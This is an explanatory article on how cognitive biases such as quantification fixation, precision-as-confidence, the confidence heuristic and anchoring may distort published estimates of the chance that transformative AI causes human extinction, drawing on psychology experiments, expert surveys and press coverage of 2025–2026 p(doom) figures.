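# Cognitive biases in estimating the risk of transformative AI

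## What is being estimated, and what would count as a bias?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Some people who build or study it believe it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them have estimated the probability of such a catastrophe, known as p(doom). The term seems to go back to a Boston programmer in 2009, according to L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularized it.

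No catastrophe caused by transformative AI has ever happened, so nobody can look up how likely one is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people estimate things they cannot look up, and have found that different people make the same errors in the same direction. Two kinds of error matter most for AI: people tend to think a risk is better founded when it is expressed as a number, and they tend to judge likelihood by resemblance to a few known examples or a vivid story. Some critics argue that these errors lead people to overestimate the risk from AI, and others that they lead people to overlook it. Evaluating either claim requires specifying what people are estimating and what would make an estimate biased rather than merely uncertain.

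### The published figures

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, where he works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In September 2026 he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arising once AI systems begin to improve themselves. His estimate is unusually definite because it names both an outcome and a time span.

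Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, puts the risk from AI at 10–20%, and the press has attached that range to several different events. Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that in April 2025 he told an interviewer there was roughly this chance of AI systems taking over, and called the figure a "wild guess". CBS News, which conducted the interview, described it as the chance that AI would "eventually" take control, and gave no deadline. In Rogelberg (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, the same range is the chance that AI wipes out humanity after someone develops superintelligence. The Conversation reports it as the chance of extinction within three decades. Hinton may well have said each of these things at some point. But a takeover need not kill anyone, and a reader who sees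 only the percentage cannot tell which event it refers to.

The figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is vaguer still. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave no date and didn't say what either outcome would involve. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a middling future, so they are probably closer to a manner of speaking than to a worked-out forecast. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, cites the same Axios report as the source for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

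Even Hubinger's definite wording was changed in later reports. The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortened his time span to "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made it "by 2030". If the danger were the same every year, this change would more than double the annual risk, from about 1% for 10% over ten years to about 2.4% for 10% between September 2026 and the end of 2030.

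Other individuals' estimates span nearly the whole scale. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, told an interviewer that he saw a more than 50% chance that humanity does not have a decade left, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. According to the same article, some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

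Expert panels work from written definitions, and these differ too. On one panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this as the death of more than 10% of the world's population, directly caused by AI. In a study led from MIT, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to prove catastrophic by 2030, but they were answering a different question. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, more than a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion, counted as catastrophic in that study. The first panel's threshold for deaths was about 800 times higher.

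Some disagreements remain even after differences in definition are taken into account. Anyone who puts the probability of AI killing all humans by 2036 above 10% must also put the probability of AI killing at least a tenth of them by 2050 above 10%, because the first event would also count as the second. Hubinger's probability for the second event, the one the Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated, is therefore at least five times theirs. Answers also vary widely when everyone is asked the same question. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said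 that too little is known for any estimate.

### Probability without a frequency

Most probabilities that people encounter in daily life are based on records of past events. Shendruk contrasts p(doom) with the chance of rain, which is based on physics and centuries of observations, and the chance of dying in an air crash, which is based on more than a hundred years of safety data. AI has never caused human extinction, and nobody would be left to record it if it had. She concludes that p(doom) is a hunch expressed as a percentage.

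In a 2024 essay, reissued in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to try to persuade a sceptic of a probability. The first is induction from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A motor insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accident rate among similar drivers. The second is deduction from a trusted model. This helps with asteroid impact, a rare case among existential risks, because physics and the record of past impacts together yield an estimate. The third is subjective estimation, which is all that remains for AI because it has neither a close reference class nor a trusted model. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree.

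A subjective probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something given what they know. Two people with the same evidence can hold different subjective probabilities. The number has a definite meaning even when there is no frequency to measure. For example, someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% considers it exactly as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of 100 balls, ten of which are red.

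On this reading, "hunch" is a fair description of p(doom) but not yet an objection to it, because degrees of belief are all anyone has about a single unprecedented event. But the number doesn't show how easily the belief would change. A person may give 50% to heads for a coin that has come up heads in half of ten thousand tosses, and also 50% to a proposition he knows nothing about. Ten more tosses will hardly change the first belief, while a single good argument could overturn the second. Hinton's range is clearly the second kind of belief. In the interview where he offered 10–20%, he also said that the chance was very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that almost all the experts could agree on this. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside AI laboratories.

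### Two standards of error

A heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person answers a hard question by answering an easier one. For example, most people say that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park", but R is more common as the third letter. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published this finding in 1973. Yudkowsky uses it in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* to explain how heuristics that often give good answers quickly also produce systematic errors.

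A bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, so errors that are too high as often as too low do not count. Disagreement alone does not prove bias either. Yampolskiy and LeCun cannot both be close to the truth, but the gap between their estimates does not show which of them is wrong, or that a mental shortcut caused the error. Researchers use two standards, and people often switch between them when making claims about AI risk.

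Accuracy is how closely judgements match what happens. Answers to factual questions can be checked directly. For probabilities, the usual measure is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events to which a person gives a 10% chance should occur. Yudkowsky reports an experiment in which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa collected answers to 1,000 general-knowledge questions. For each question, the respondent gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value. About 20 true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Experts can do as badly. When physicians estimated the chance of pneumonia for 1,531 patients with a cough, fewer than 20% of the patients given an average chance of about 88% had it.

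A person's estimates are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, whatever the facts turn out to be. One rule is that an event can't be more probable than another event that includes it. Extinction by 2050 includes extinction by 2036, so a person who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 and 5% to extinction by 2050 has made a mistake. If the estimates were about an event that people would survive, betting on them would lose the person money. They would pay $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens by 2036, and sell for $5 a ticket worth $100 if it happens by 2050. They would then lose $5 if the event happens by 2036 or doesn't happen by 2050, and $105 if it happens in between.

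A requirement closely related to coherence is that an estimate should not depend on how the question is worded. When two phrasings of the same question produce different answers, psychologists call this a framing effect. It has already appeared in estimates of existential risk. In the discussion beneath *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the researchers behind a large forecasting tournament recalled that the team was surprised by how much using percentages or odds changed the public's answers.

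Tests of coherence and of wording need only the answers, so researchers can run them today. A test of accuracy also needs the outcome, which makes AI catastrophe awkward even by the standards of long-range forecasting, because if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Survival would also be weak evidence. Suppose that humanity is still here in September 2036. A forecaster who had put the risk at 10% thought survival 90% likely, and one who had put it at 0.1% thought survival 99.9% likely, so survival favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.11. Against Soares's figure of more than 50%, the factor would be about two or more, which is still little to learn from a ten-year wait. Researchers can check forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, but they then have to argue that skill on those questions carries over to this one.

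If answers are incoherent or shift with the wording of the question, at least one of them is wrong. The tests available now cannot identify which one, so they cannot by themselves establish whether people overestimate or underestimate the danger. Coherence also does not make a belief true. It is coherent to assign 99.99% to AI catastrophe and 0.01% to survival, or to assign the reverse.

### Where the subject comes from

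Tversky and Kahneman's experiments of the 1970s grew into a field of psychology, the heuristics and biases programme. Its experiments mostly used everyday or trivial material, such as letters in words, general knowledge and causes of death. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in a volume on global catastrophic risks applied the findings to dangers that could end humanity. He wrote that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet, and that there should be. He also used himself as a bad example, because he had once announced a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. By the time of the chapter, that looked to him like "complete gibberish", and he could no longer say where the numbers had come from.

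Yudkowsky assured his readers that the experimental results were robust. Over the next decade, many well-known findings in psychology failed to replicate. So when the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted an overview of biases in 2018 for a research agenda on AI and human survival, he included only those that he thought had replicated well and were clearly relevant to AI. A prospective co-author asked him to remove the overview from the agenda, arguing that academic AI researchers would know too little cognitive science to follow it. Critch released it some years later.

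Yudkowsky called research on biases "dangerous knowledge" because a person who learns about a new kind of error notices it first in other people. His warning applies to everyone in this debate. He cited experiments in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and those who knew the most about politics were the most prone to this because they could think of more counterarguments. For the same reason, Yudkowsky made a habit of never discussing overconfidence before explaining confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

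Yudkowsky advised refuting an opponent's factual errors before discussing their psychology, and suggested that the psychology is irrelevant if there are no errors. His chapter is only partly even-handed. It warns that vivid detail can make both threats and reassurances seem more plausible than they are, but it answers the question of why so few people act on existential risks with a long list of biases that would make them complacent. The list is one-sided partly because of the question he chose. Someone who asked why so many AI researchers expect a catastrophe could draw up an equally long list from the same experiments.

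## Why does a risk seem better founded once it has a number?

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can call it "a real possibility" or put it at 10%. Both statements may express the same belief and rest on the same evidence, yet several critics of p(doom) think people trust the percentage more than they should. Psychologists have found three effects that could explain this. People give more weight to information when it is expressed in numbers rather than words, they take an exact number as a sign that the speaker is confident, and they tend to believe confident speakers. These effects come from different experiments and fail under different conditions. The experiments used hotels, prices and photographs of suspects, so applying the results to AI is an extrapolation.

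### Numbers outweigh words

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) found that people who face a trade-off tend to favour the option that does better on whatever they see in numbers, a tendency the paper calls quantification fixation. The researchers ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants and preregistered all of them, recording their predictions and methods before collecting any data. Participants typically chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which respect to present in numbers and which in words or pictures.

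One of the experiments used probabilities, which makes it the closest to p(doom). Its 2,000 participants imagined being managers who had to promote one of two software engineers. The first engineer was more likely to advance (95% against 80%), and the second was more likely to stay with the company (90% against 70%). Some participants saw all four likelihoods as percentages, and others saw them all as phrases, such as "almost certain" for 95%. The first engineer was chosen by 27.9% and 32.7% of these groups respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When only the likelihood of advancement was in numbers, 44.2% chose the first engineer. When only the likelihood of staying was in numbers, 21.8% did. The researchers told participants which percentage each phrase stood for, so vague wording can't explain the shift.

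The effect is moderate. In an experiment on hotels, 51.6% of participants chose the more expensive and better-rated hotel when the ratings were in numbers, compared with 33.0% when the prices were. This gap is 0.38 on a statistic called *h*, for which 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The value of *h* was 0.25 when participants hired a worker for a task that earned them real money, and 0.62 when a representative sample of 602 Americans chose a charity to receive a dollar. Participants in the hiring task earned 6% less when the less useful of two test scores was the one in numbers.

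Chang and colleagues think that much of the effect arises because numbers are easy to compare. It is easy to see that 95 is 15 more than 80, but harder to judge the distance between "almost certain" and "a very good chance". They tested this by making the numbers harder to compare. Participants chose between two plans for a park, one with a higher benefit to the community and one with higher efficiency. With scores of 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the high-benefit park when the benefit was given in numbers, and 75.0% did when the efficiency was. When other participants saw the same scores written as 51/68 and 23/92, the effect disappeared, and the difference was slightly reversed (72.7% against 78.4%).

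In the charity experiment, people who felt comfortable with numbers showed more quantification fixation, while actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. People who share p(doom) estimates are presumably more comfortable with numbers than most, so there is little reason to expect them to avoid this bias.

However, quantification fixation concerns how heavily people weigh one consideration against another, and does not show that they think a number is better supported by evidence. Chang and colleagues list that as a question for future research. They also found the effect both when participants saw a single price and when they saw a range, such as $25 to $45, so false precision (stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows) is not the main cause.

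This effect could make readers either more or less cautious about AI. A reader who sees a 10% risk of extinction next to a general promise of scientific progress might lean towards caution. But the benefits of AI are often expressed as numbers too. When Hubinger gave his estimate, Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Seeing that sum next to a warning about "loss of control" that has no number might make a reader less cautious.

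### Exact numbers sound confident

*Show Me the Numbers*, a 2014 paper by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer, bears more directly on trust. The Association for Psychological Science describes its two experiments in *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In one, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, and judged how confident each person was. They thought that people who gave decimals, such as 20.85 miles, were more confident than people who gave whole numbers, such as 21 miles.

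The other experiment tested whether this impression affects whose advice people want. In a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, participants estimated the prices of three objects with the help of suggestions from an audience. Some audience members suggested round prices, such as $60, and others suggested exact ones, such as $63, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. When participants then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had suggested exact prices.

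Most published p(doom) figures are round numbers, such as 10%, 20% or 25%, so by this measure they should sound rather tentative. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is the obvious exception. Figures from forecasting tournaments often look more exact. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a record of exceptional accuracy on short-term questions. Both figures are medians of individual judgements that varied widely. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates, for example, ran from 0.25% to 12%. But the second decimal place might make 0.38% look like the result of a calculation.

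Jerez-Fernandez and her colleagues compared numbers only with other numbers, but even a round percentage is more precise than words. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* compares "a 20% chance of rain" with "an unlikely chance of rain" and suggests that listeners may take the percentage's greater precision as a sign of expertise, unless they think it is unwarranted. This is probably the comparison that matters for p(doom), since speakers choose between 10% and "a real possibility" far more often than between 10% and 10.4%.

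Treating precision as a sign of knowledge is often sensible. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, showed 40 people a list of facts with four-digit answers and later tested them on half of the list. None of the true answers ended in zero, but about half of the participants' answers did, because people rounded when they were unsure. A participant's more precise answers tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Precision correlated more strongly with participants' stated confidence (0.42).

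So precision carries a little information, but from a few people it carries none. Seven of the 40 participants never rounded. Their answers were off by 23.3% on average, against 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suspect that they filled in the last digits more or less at random. The participants who did round had seen the right answers a few minutes earlier, so when they gave an exact answer, it could mean that they remembered it. No forecaster of AI catastrophe has seen the right answer, so an exact p(doom) can only mean that the speaker has thought hard or is repeating the output of a calculation without rounding it.

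### Confident speakers persuade

If a number makes a speaker seem confident, it also makes the speaker more persuasive, because listeners who cannot judge what a speaker knows go by how sure the speaker sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested whether people with better information are more confident, and whether their confidence then persuades others.

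In the first of three experiments, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect. Both partners looked at the same nine photographs, and each also had a computer-made portrait like those police produce from a witness's description. One partner's portrait closely resembled one of the photographs, while the other's resembled none of them. The partners could talk but could not show each other their portraits, and their pay depended on both of their choices. In a pilot study, people working alone had picked the right face 73% of the time with a good portrait and 7% of the time with a poor one. Those with a poor portrait had also felt much less sure of their choices.

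The results confirmed the heuristic. The students with good evidence were more confident, and their confidence helped to persuade their partners. The effect was much larger in a second experiment that used geometric shapes instead of faces. In a third, it was about as strong by instant message as face to face, so it doesn't depend on tone of voice or body language. Students with good evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, which may itself have been persuasive.

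Deferring to confidence was wise in these experiments because the researchers had arranged for the more confident person usually to be right. Pulford and colleagues stress that the heuristic works only if people express confidence in proportion to what they know, and if speaker and listener want the same outcome. A used-car dealer may sound sure that a car will last five more years, and may know far more about it than the customer, but the customer has good reason to discount that confidence because the dealer wants to sell the car.

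Neither condition is easy to check for p(doom). Earlier research that Pulford and colleagues review suggests that people assume a confident speaker is accurate until they learn that the speaker has often been wrong. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so listeners who trust an overconfident forecaster of AI catastrophe have no ordinary way to learn that the forecaster is overconfident.

Forecasters can also show confidence by giving probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Price and Stone (2004) found that people preferred a financial adviser who gave more extreme judgements, and assumed that this adviser knew more. By that standard, Yampolskiy's 99.99% is a highly confident forecast, while Hinton's 10–20% is not. The heuristic should therefore favour people with extreme views at either end of the debate over those in between.

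Some people are more susceptible than others. In the experiments reported in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who did badly on a short test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify such confidence.

People who say they are certain can sound less confident as a result. Teigen and Juanchich's *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* reports nine studies with 2,784 participants. In one, people imagined two men in a pub. The first said that a town was 50 miles away, and the second said he was certain that another town was 50 miles away. Of those who compared the statements, 58% thought the first man was more confident. Calling a claim certain may remind listeners that somebody could dispute it. The researchers also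 found that "it is certain" was more credible than "I am certain", apparently because the impersonal phrase sounds less like one person's judgement. A bare percentage has both advantages, since it includes no claim of certainty and mentions no speaker.

### When a number stops persuading

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, argue that listeners respond to what they think a speaker means by being precise. In ordinary conversation, people expect one another to give as much detail as they can justify and the listener needs. Someone who hears that a race took 2 hours, 48 minutes and 2.92 seconds will assume that the fractions of a second mattered, and so that the finish was close. If this account is right, precision should lose its effect when the listener has no reason to think the speaker chose it deliberately.

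Zhang and Schwarz tested this by asking 112 Americans to guess what a shop had paid for a DVD drive, given its retail price. When the retailer gave the price as $30, participants guessed that the shop had paid $8.20 less. When the retailer gave it as $29.75, they guessed only $4.70 less. The exact price kept their estimates closer to it, an example of the anchoring discussed in the next section. Other participants believed that a computer program had calculated the price as an average over three shops, and their guesses did not differ significantly between the round price ($7.60 less) and the exact one ($8.10 less).

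The effect of a precise number also depended on its relevance to the estimate. In another study, participants learned that LeBron James, the league's fifth-best shooter, made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots, then guessed another player's shooting percentage. The extra decimal raised their estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41.0% to 47.3%. It made no reliable difference for the player ranked 108th, presumably because James's exact figure isn't needed to guess how a much worse shooter performs.

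The result most relevant to AI dates from 2012, and Zhang and Schwarz summarise it in the same paper. Precision had no influence when listeners thought the speaker was untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent in the subject. If the same holds for p(doom), a percentage from an AI company's employee should impress people who consider the employee an honest expert, but not those who think the employee is trying to sell something or guessing without the relevant expertise.

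### The charge against p(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to AI in the original 2024 version of their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that people are strongly biased towards treating quantified risks as more valid than qualitative ones, because people are used to probabilities that come from a grounded method. In the subtitle, they call p(doom) figures speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

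This is a reasonable explanation of how the bias might arise, but the essay cites no experiment to show that it does. Its opening example also points to a limit on the bias. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether readers would take them seriously if they announced an 80% probability that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. They expect not, and they are surely right. Adding a number doesn't make a claim credible if listeners find it absurd or if it comes from people with no standing to make it. If the bias exists, it must apply to claims that listeners already find plausible enough to consider.

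The essay's best-known example concerns Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that 15% is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic, which would put their threshold near 0.015%. They conclude that policymakers turn numbers back into vague feelings. Experts convert their intuitions into percentages, and officials then sort the percentages into rough categories such as "small", losing the apparent precision.

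Khan's remark is good evidence that a p(doom) can mean very different things to different people. It is weaker evidence that numbers make the risk seem better founded, and it does not show that they make it more frightening, since she used hers to reassure. She may have been comparing her figure with other people's, and 15% is optimistic among people who give 50% or more. That would fit Chang and colleagues' explanation that numbers matter because they are easy to compare, but we can't tell from one remark what she was thinking.

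### How the figures were received in 2026

In September 2026 the argument about p(doom) reached people who had never heard the term. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post on X drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. As the press quoted it, Coxon's warning gave no probability. It said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger then wrote that Coxon was right and added his own estimate of more than 10% within ten years. Axios judged that this made the warning "vastly more explosive".

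Comparing the two posts doesn't isolate the effect of the number, because Hubinger differed from Coxon in other ways that would make his post more alarming. He still worked at Anthropic, he led the team responsible for the problem, and he admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for solving it. The same post without a percentage might have caused almost as much of a stir.

The attribution of the percentage changed as it spread. Hubinger had written "I personally think", and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that the estimate was his own and not his company's. The summary of the Los Angeles Times article attributed it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", in the plural, and the headline left out the researchers and asked whether there is "really a 10% chance". One person's degree of belief was now presented as a property of the world. In Teigen and Juanchich's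 studies, the same change, from "I am certain" to "it is certain", made statements more credible. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* went further and joked that the figure was slightly below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs, a comparison it could not have made with a phrase like "a real possibility".

Expressions of doubt also tend to get lost. Hinton called his 10–20% a "wild guess", but later reports often gave only the range. According to a *Paper summary* on the forum LessWrong, researchers ran five surveys in which people saw a number alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that it was uncertain. The statement in words made the number seem more uncertain than the range did. Readers who see Hinton's range without the words "wild guess" therefore probably miss the more effective of his two warnings.

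Critics thought that the number made Hubinger's claim seem more authoritative than it was. Shendruk wrote that 10% "sounds scientific", as if Hubinger knew something that others didn't. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argued that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear such a figure from a head of alignment science and assume that it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions. Both may be right, but neither offers data on what readers assumed. In Gold's account, the job title might also have been enough to give that impression without the percentage.

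Axios attributed the uproar to a difference in how insiders and outsiders talk about risk. People outside the AI laboratories took the insiders' shorthand for uncertainty as a safety warning, as they would if Boeing's head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

The public may not have misunderstood as much as this suggests. A person's 10% estimate of the chance of extinction is still 10% if they are deeply uncertain, and uncertainty about an aircraft would be a reason to ground it. Hubinger evidently meant to raise an alarm, since he wrote in the same post that AI could kill all humans. Listeners were wrong only if they thought he had measured the risk the way Boeing measures the risk of engine failure, and we can't tell from the uproar how many did.

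Many people also distrusted the speaker. Axios reports that commentators widely described Hubinger's post as either a disastrous gaffe or a calculated attempt to market Anthropic through fear before its flotation. According to the Los Angeles Times, some cynics thought the big AI companies wanted regulation to keep out new competitors. Zhang and Schwarz's findings imply that putting a number on the risk should not have made it more credible to people who believed this.

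Opinion polls give little sign that the figure changed many minds. In October 2025, nearly a year before Hubinger's post, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said somewhat or very likely. A poll for Politico a few days after the post asked a different question. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, but that total is not comparable with YouGov's 53%, because a person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely.

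One series of polls did ask the same question before and after. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 respondents, sampling error alone could account for that change. In addition, the question was about AI's present effects, and extinction was only one of several AI stories in the news that month.

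### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared people told about an AI risk in numbers with people told about the same risk in words. The claim that a number makes the risk of AI catastrophe seem better founded is therefore an inference from laboratory tasks on other topics. Researchers could test it directly by showing people Hubinger's post with either "more than 10%" or a phrase that readers take to mean about the same, and asking how much evidence they think he has. Varying his job title as well would separate the effect of the number from that of the speaker.

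Existing studies of AI messages have not compared numbers with words. *From Catastrophic to Concrete (2025)* compared messages about different subjects in a test on 1,063 people, and found that warnings about existential risk mobilised them least, while warnings about jobs and children mobilised them most.

An informal poll comes a little closer to testing this. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how two researchers asked members of the American public for their p(doom), showed them one of eleven arguments, and then asked again. In the main round of 500 people, the arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion did worst. According to a reader's comment beneath the article, it told participants that experts give substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", to human extinction.

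This argument should have done well if numbers from experts simply made the risk seem better founded. The commenter suggested that participants moved towards the experts' figure. Their median estimate before they saw any argument was 11%, so for many of them this meant moving down. The poll cannot confirm the commenter's explanation, because it had no version of the argument without a number and was, according to AI Impacts, "small and scrappy". If the commenter is right, participants became less worried because they trusted the number.

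## How much does the answer depend on how the question is asked?

The Americans in AI Impacts' poll may have moved towards the experts' 5% because they trusted it. But a number can also pull people's estimates towards it when they have no reason to trust it, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone estimating p(doom) has no frequency to consult, so any number they have already seen, in a headline or in the questionnaire itself, could have a large influence. In surveys about AI, changing the question can change the answer a great deal. In the most extreme case, the same group gave two estimates of the risk of extinction from AI that differed by a factor of 600,000.

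### The pull of a number

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated that an irrelevant number can shift people's estimates, an effect called anchoring. They rigged a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants watched it spin, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

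In five studies, Janiszewski and Uy (2008) found that people's estimates stayed closer to a precise anchor than to a rounded one (*Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*). They think people adjust from an anchor in mental steps, which are smaller when the number is precise. Someone who hears that a car costs $28,000 may think in steps of $1,000, so three steps down lead to $25,000. If the price is $27,750, the steps may be only $250, and three of them lead to $27,000.

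The effect is better established than this explanation. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate part of the work, by Chandler in 2023, which confirmed that people adjust less from precise anchors. But the explanation requires people to adjust in a single direction away from an anchor, and Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence of this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. Zhang and Schwarz's experiment with the DVD drive also counts against the explanation. The exact price lost its extra influence when participants believed a computer had calculated it as an average. If precision simply made people think in smaller steps, the origin of the number shouldn't matter.

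The effect of a precise number also depends on expertise. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* reports five experiments on negotiations over houses, jewellery, cars and jobs, with 1,320 experts and amateurs. More precise opening offers anchored amateurs more strongly. With experts, extra precision helped only up to a point and then backfired, because they took it as a sign that the person making the offer was incompetent. It didn't backfire if that person gave reasons that made them seem competent.

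These results suggest that a round figure like Hinton's 10–20% should be a weaker anchor than the superforecasters' 0.38%, and that Yampolskiy's 99.99% might put experts off. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction. It would also be hard to show bias with a simple test, because Hinton's opinion is some evidence about AI, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune is no evidence about Africa. A person who moves towards Hinton's figure may just be learning from him. To demonstrate anchoring in p(doom), researchers would need to use a number that participants know is random.

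### One group of people, two answers

The most striking evidence on AI comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the 2022 tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the findings with the institute. They answered in percentages, and their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

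Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed them in an interview and recalled wondering whether the tournament had taught the team anything they couldn't have learned by asking random people on the internet (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

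The institute then gave the same group a different questionnaire. It began with ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the risk of extinction by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median answer in per cent | Median answer as 1 in X | Ratio |
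|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

When respondents answered in per cent, their typical estimate made extinction from AI 6,000 times as likely as dying from lightning. With the new questionnaire, the typical estimate made it a hundredth as likely as dying from lightning, and a third as likely as a given baby becoming president. That difference would decide almost any policy based on the estimate. With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270.

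### The format or the examples?

The new questionnaire changed the answer format and added examples for respondents to see first. Either change could have caused the drop, and the survey can't show which did.

One argument that the format affects the answer appears in the discussion beneath *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People usually see percentages when an event is reasonably likely, such as a party winning an election, and odds when it is rare, such as winning the lottery. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore pick a number that sounds very low in the format they are using, such as 2% or 1 in 30 million.

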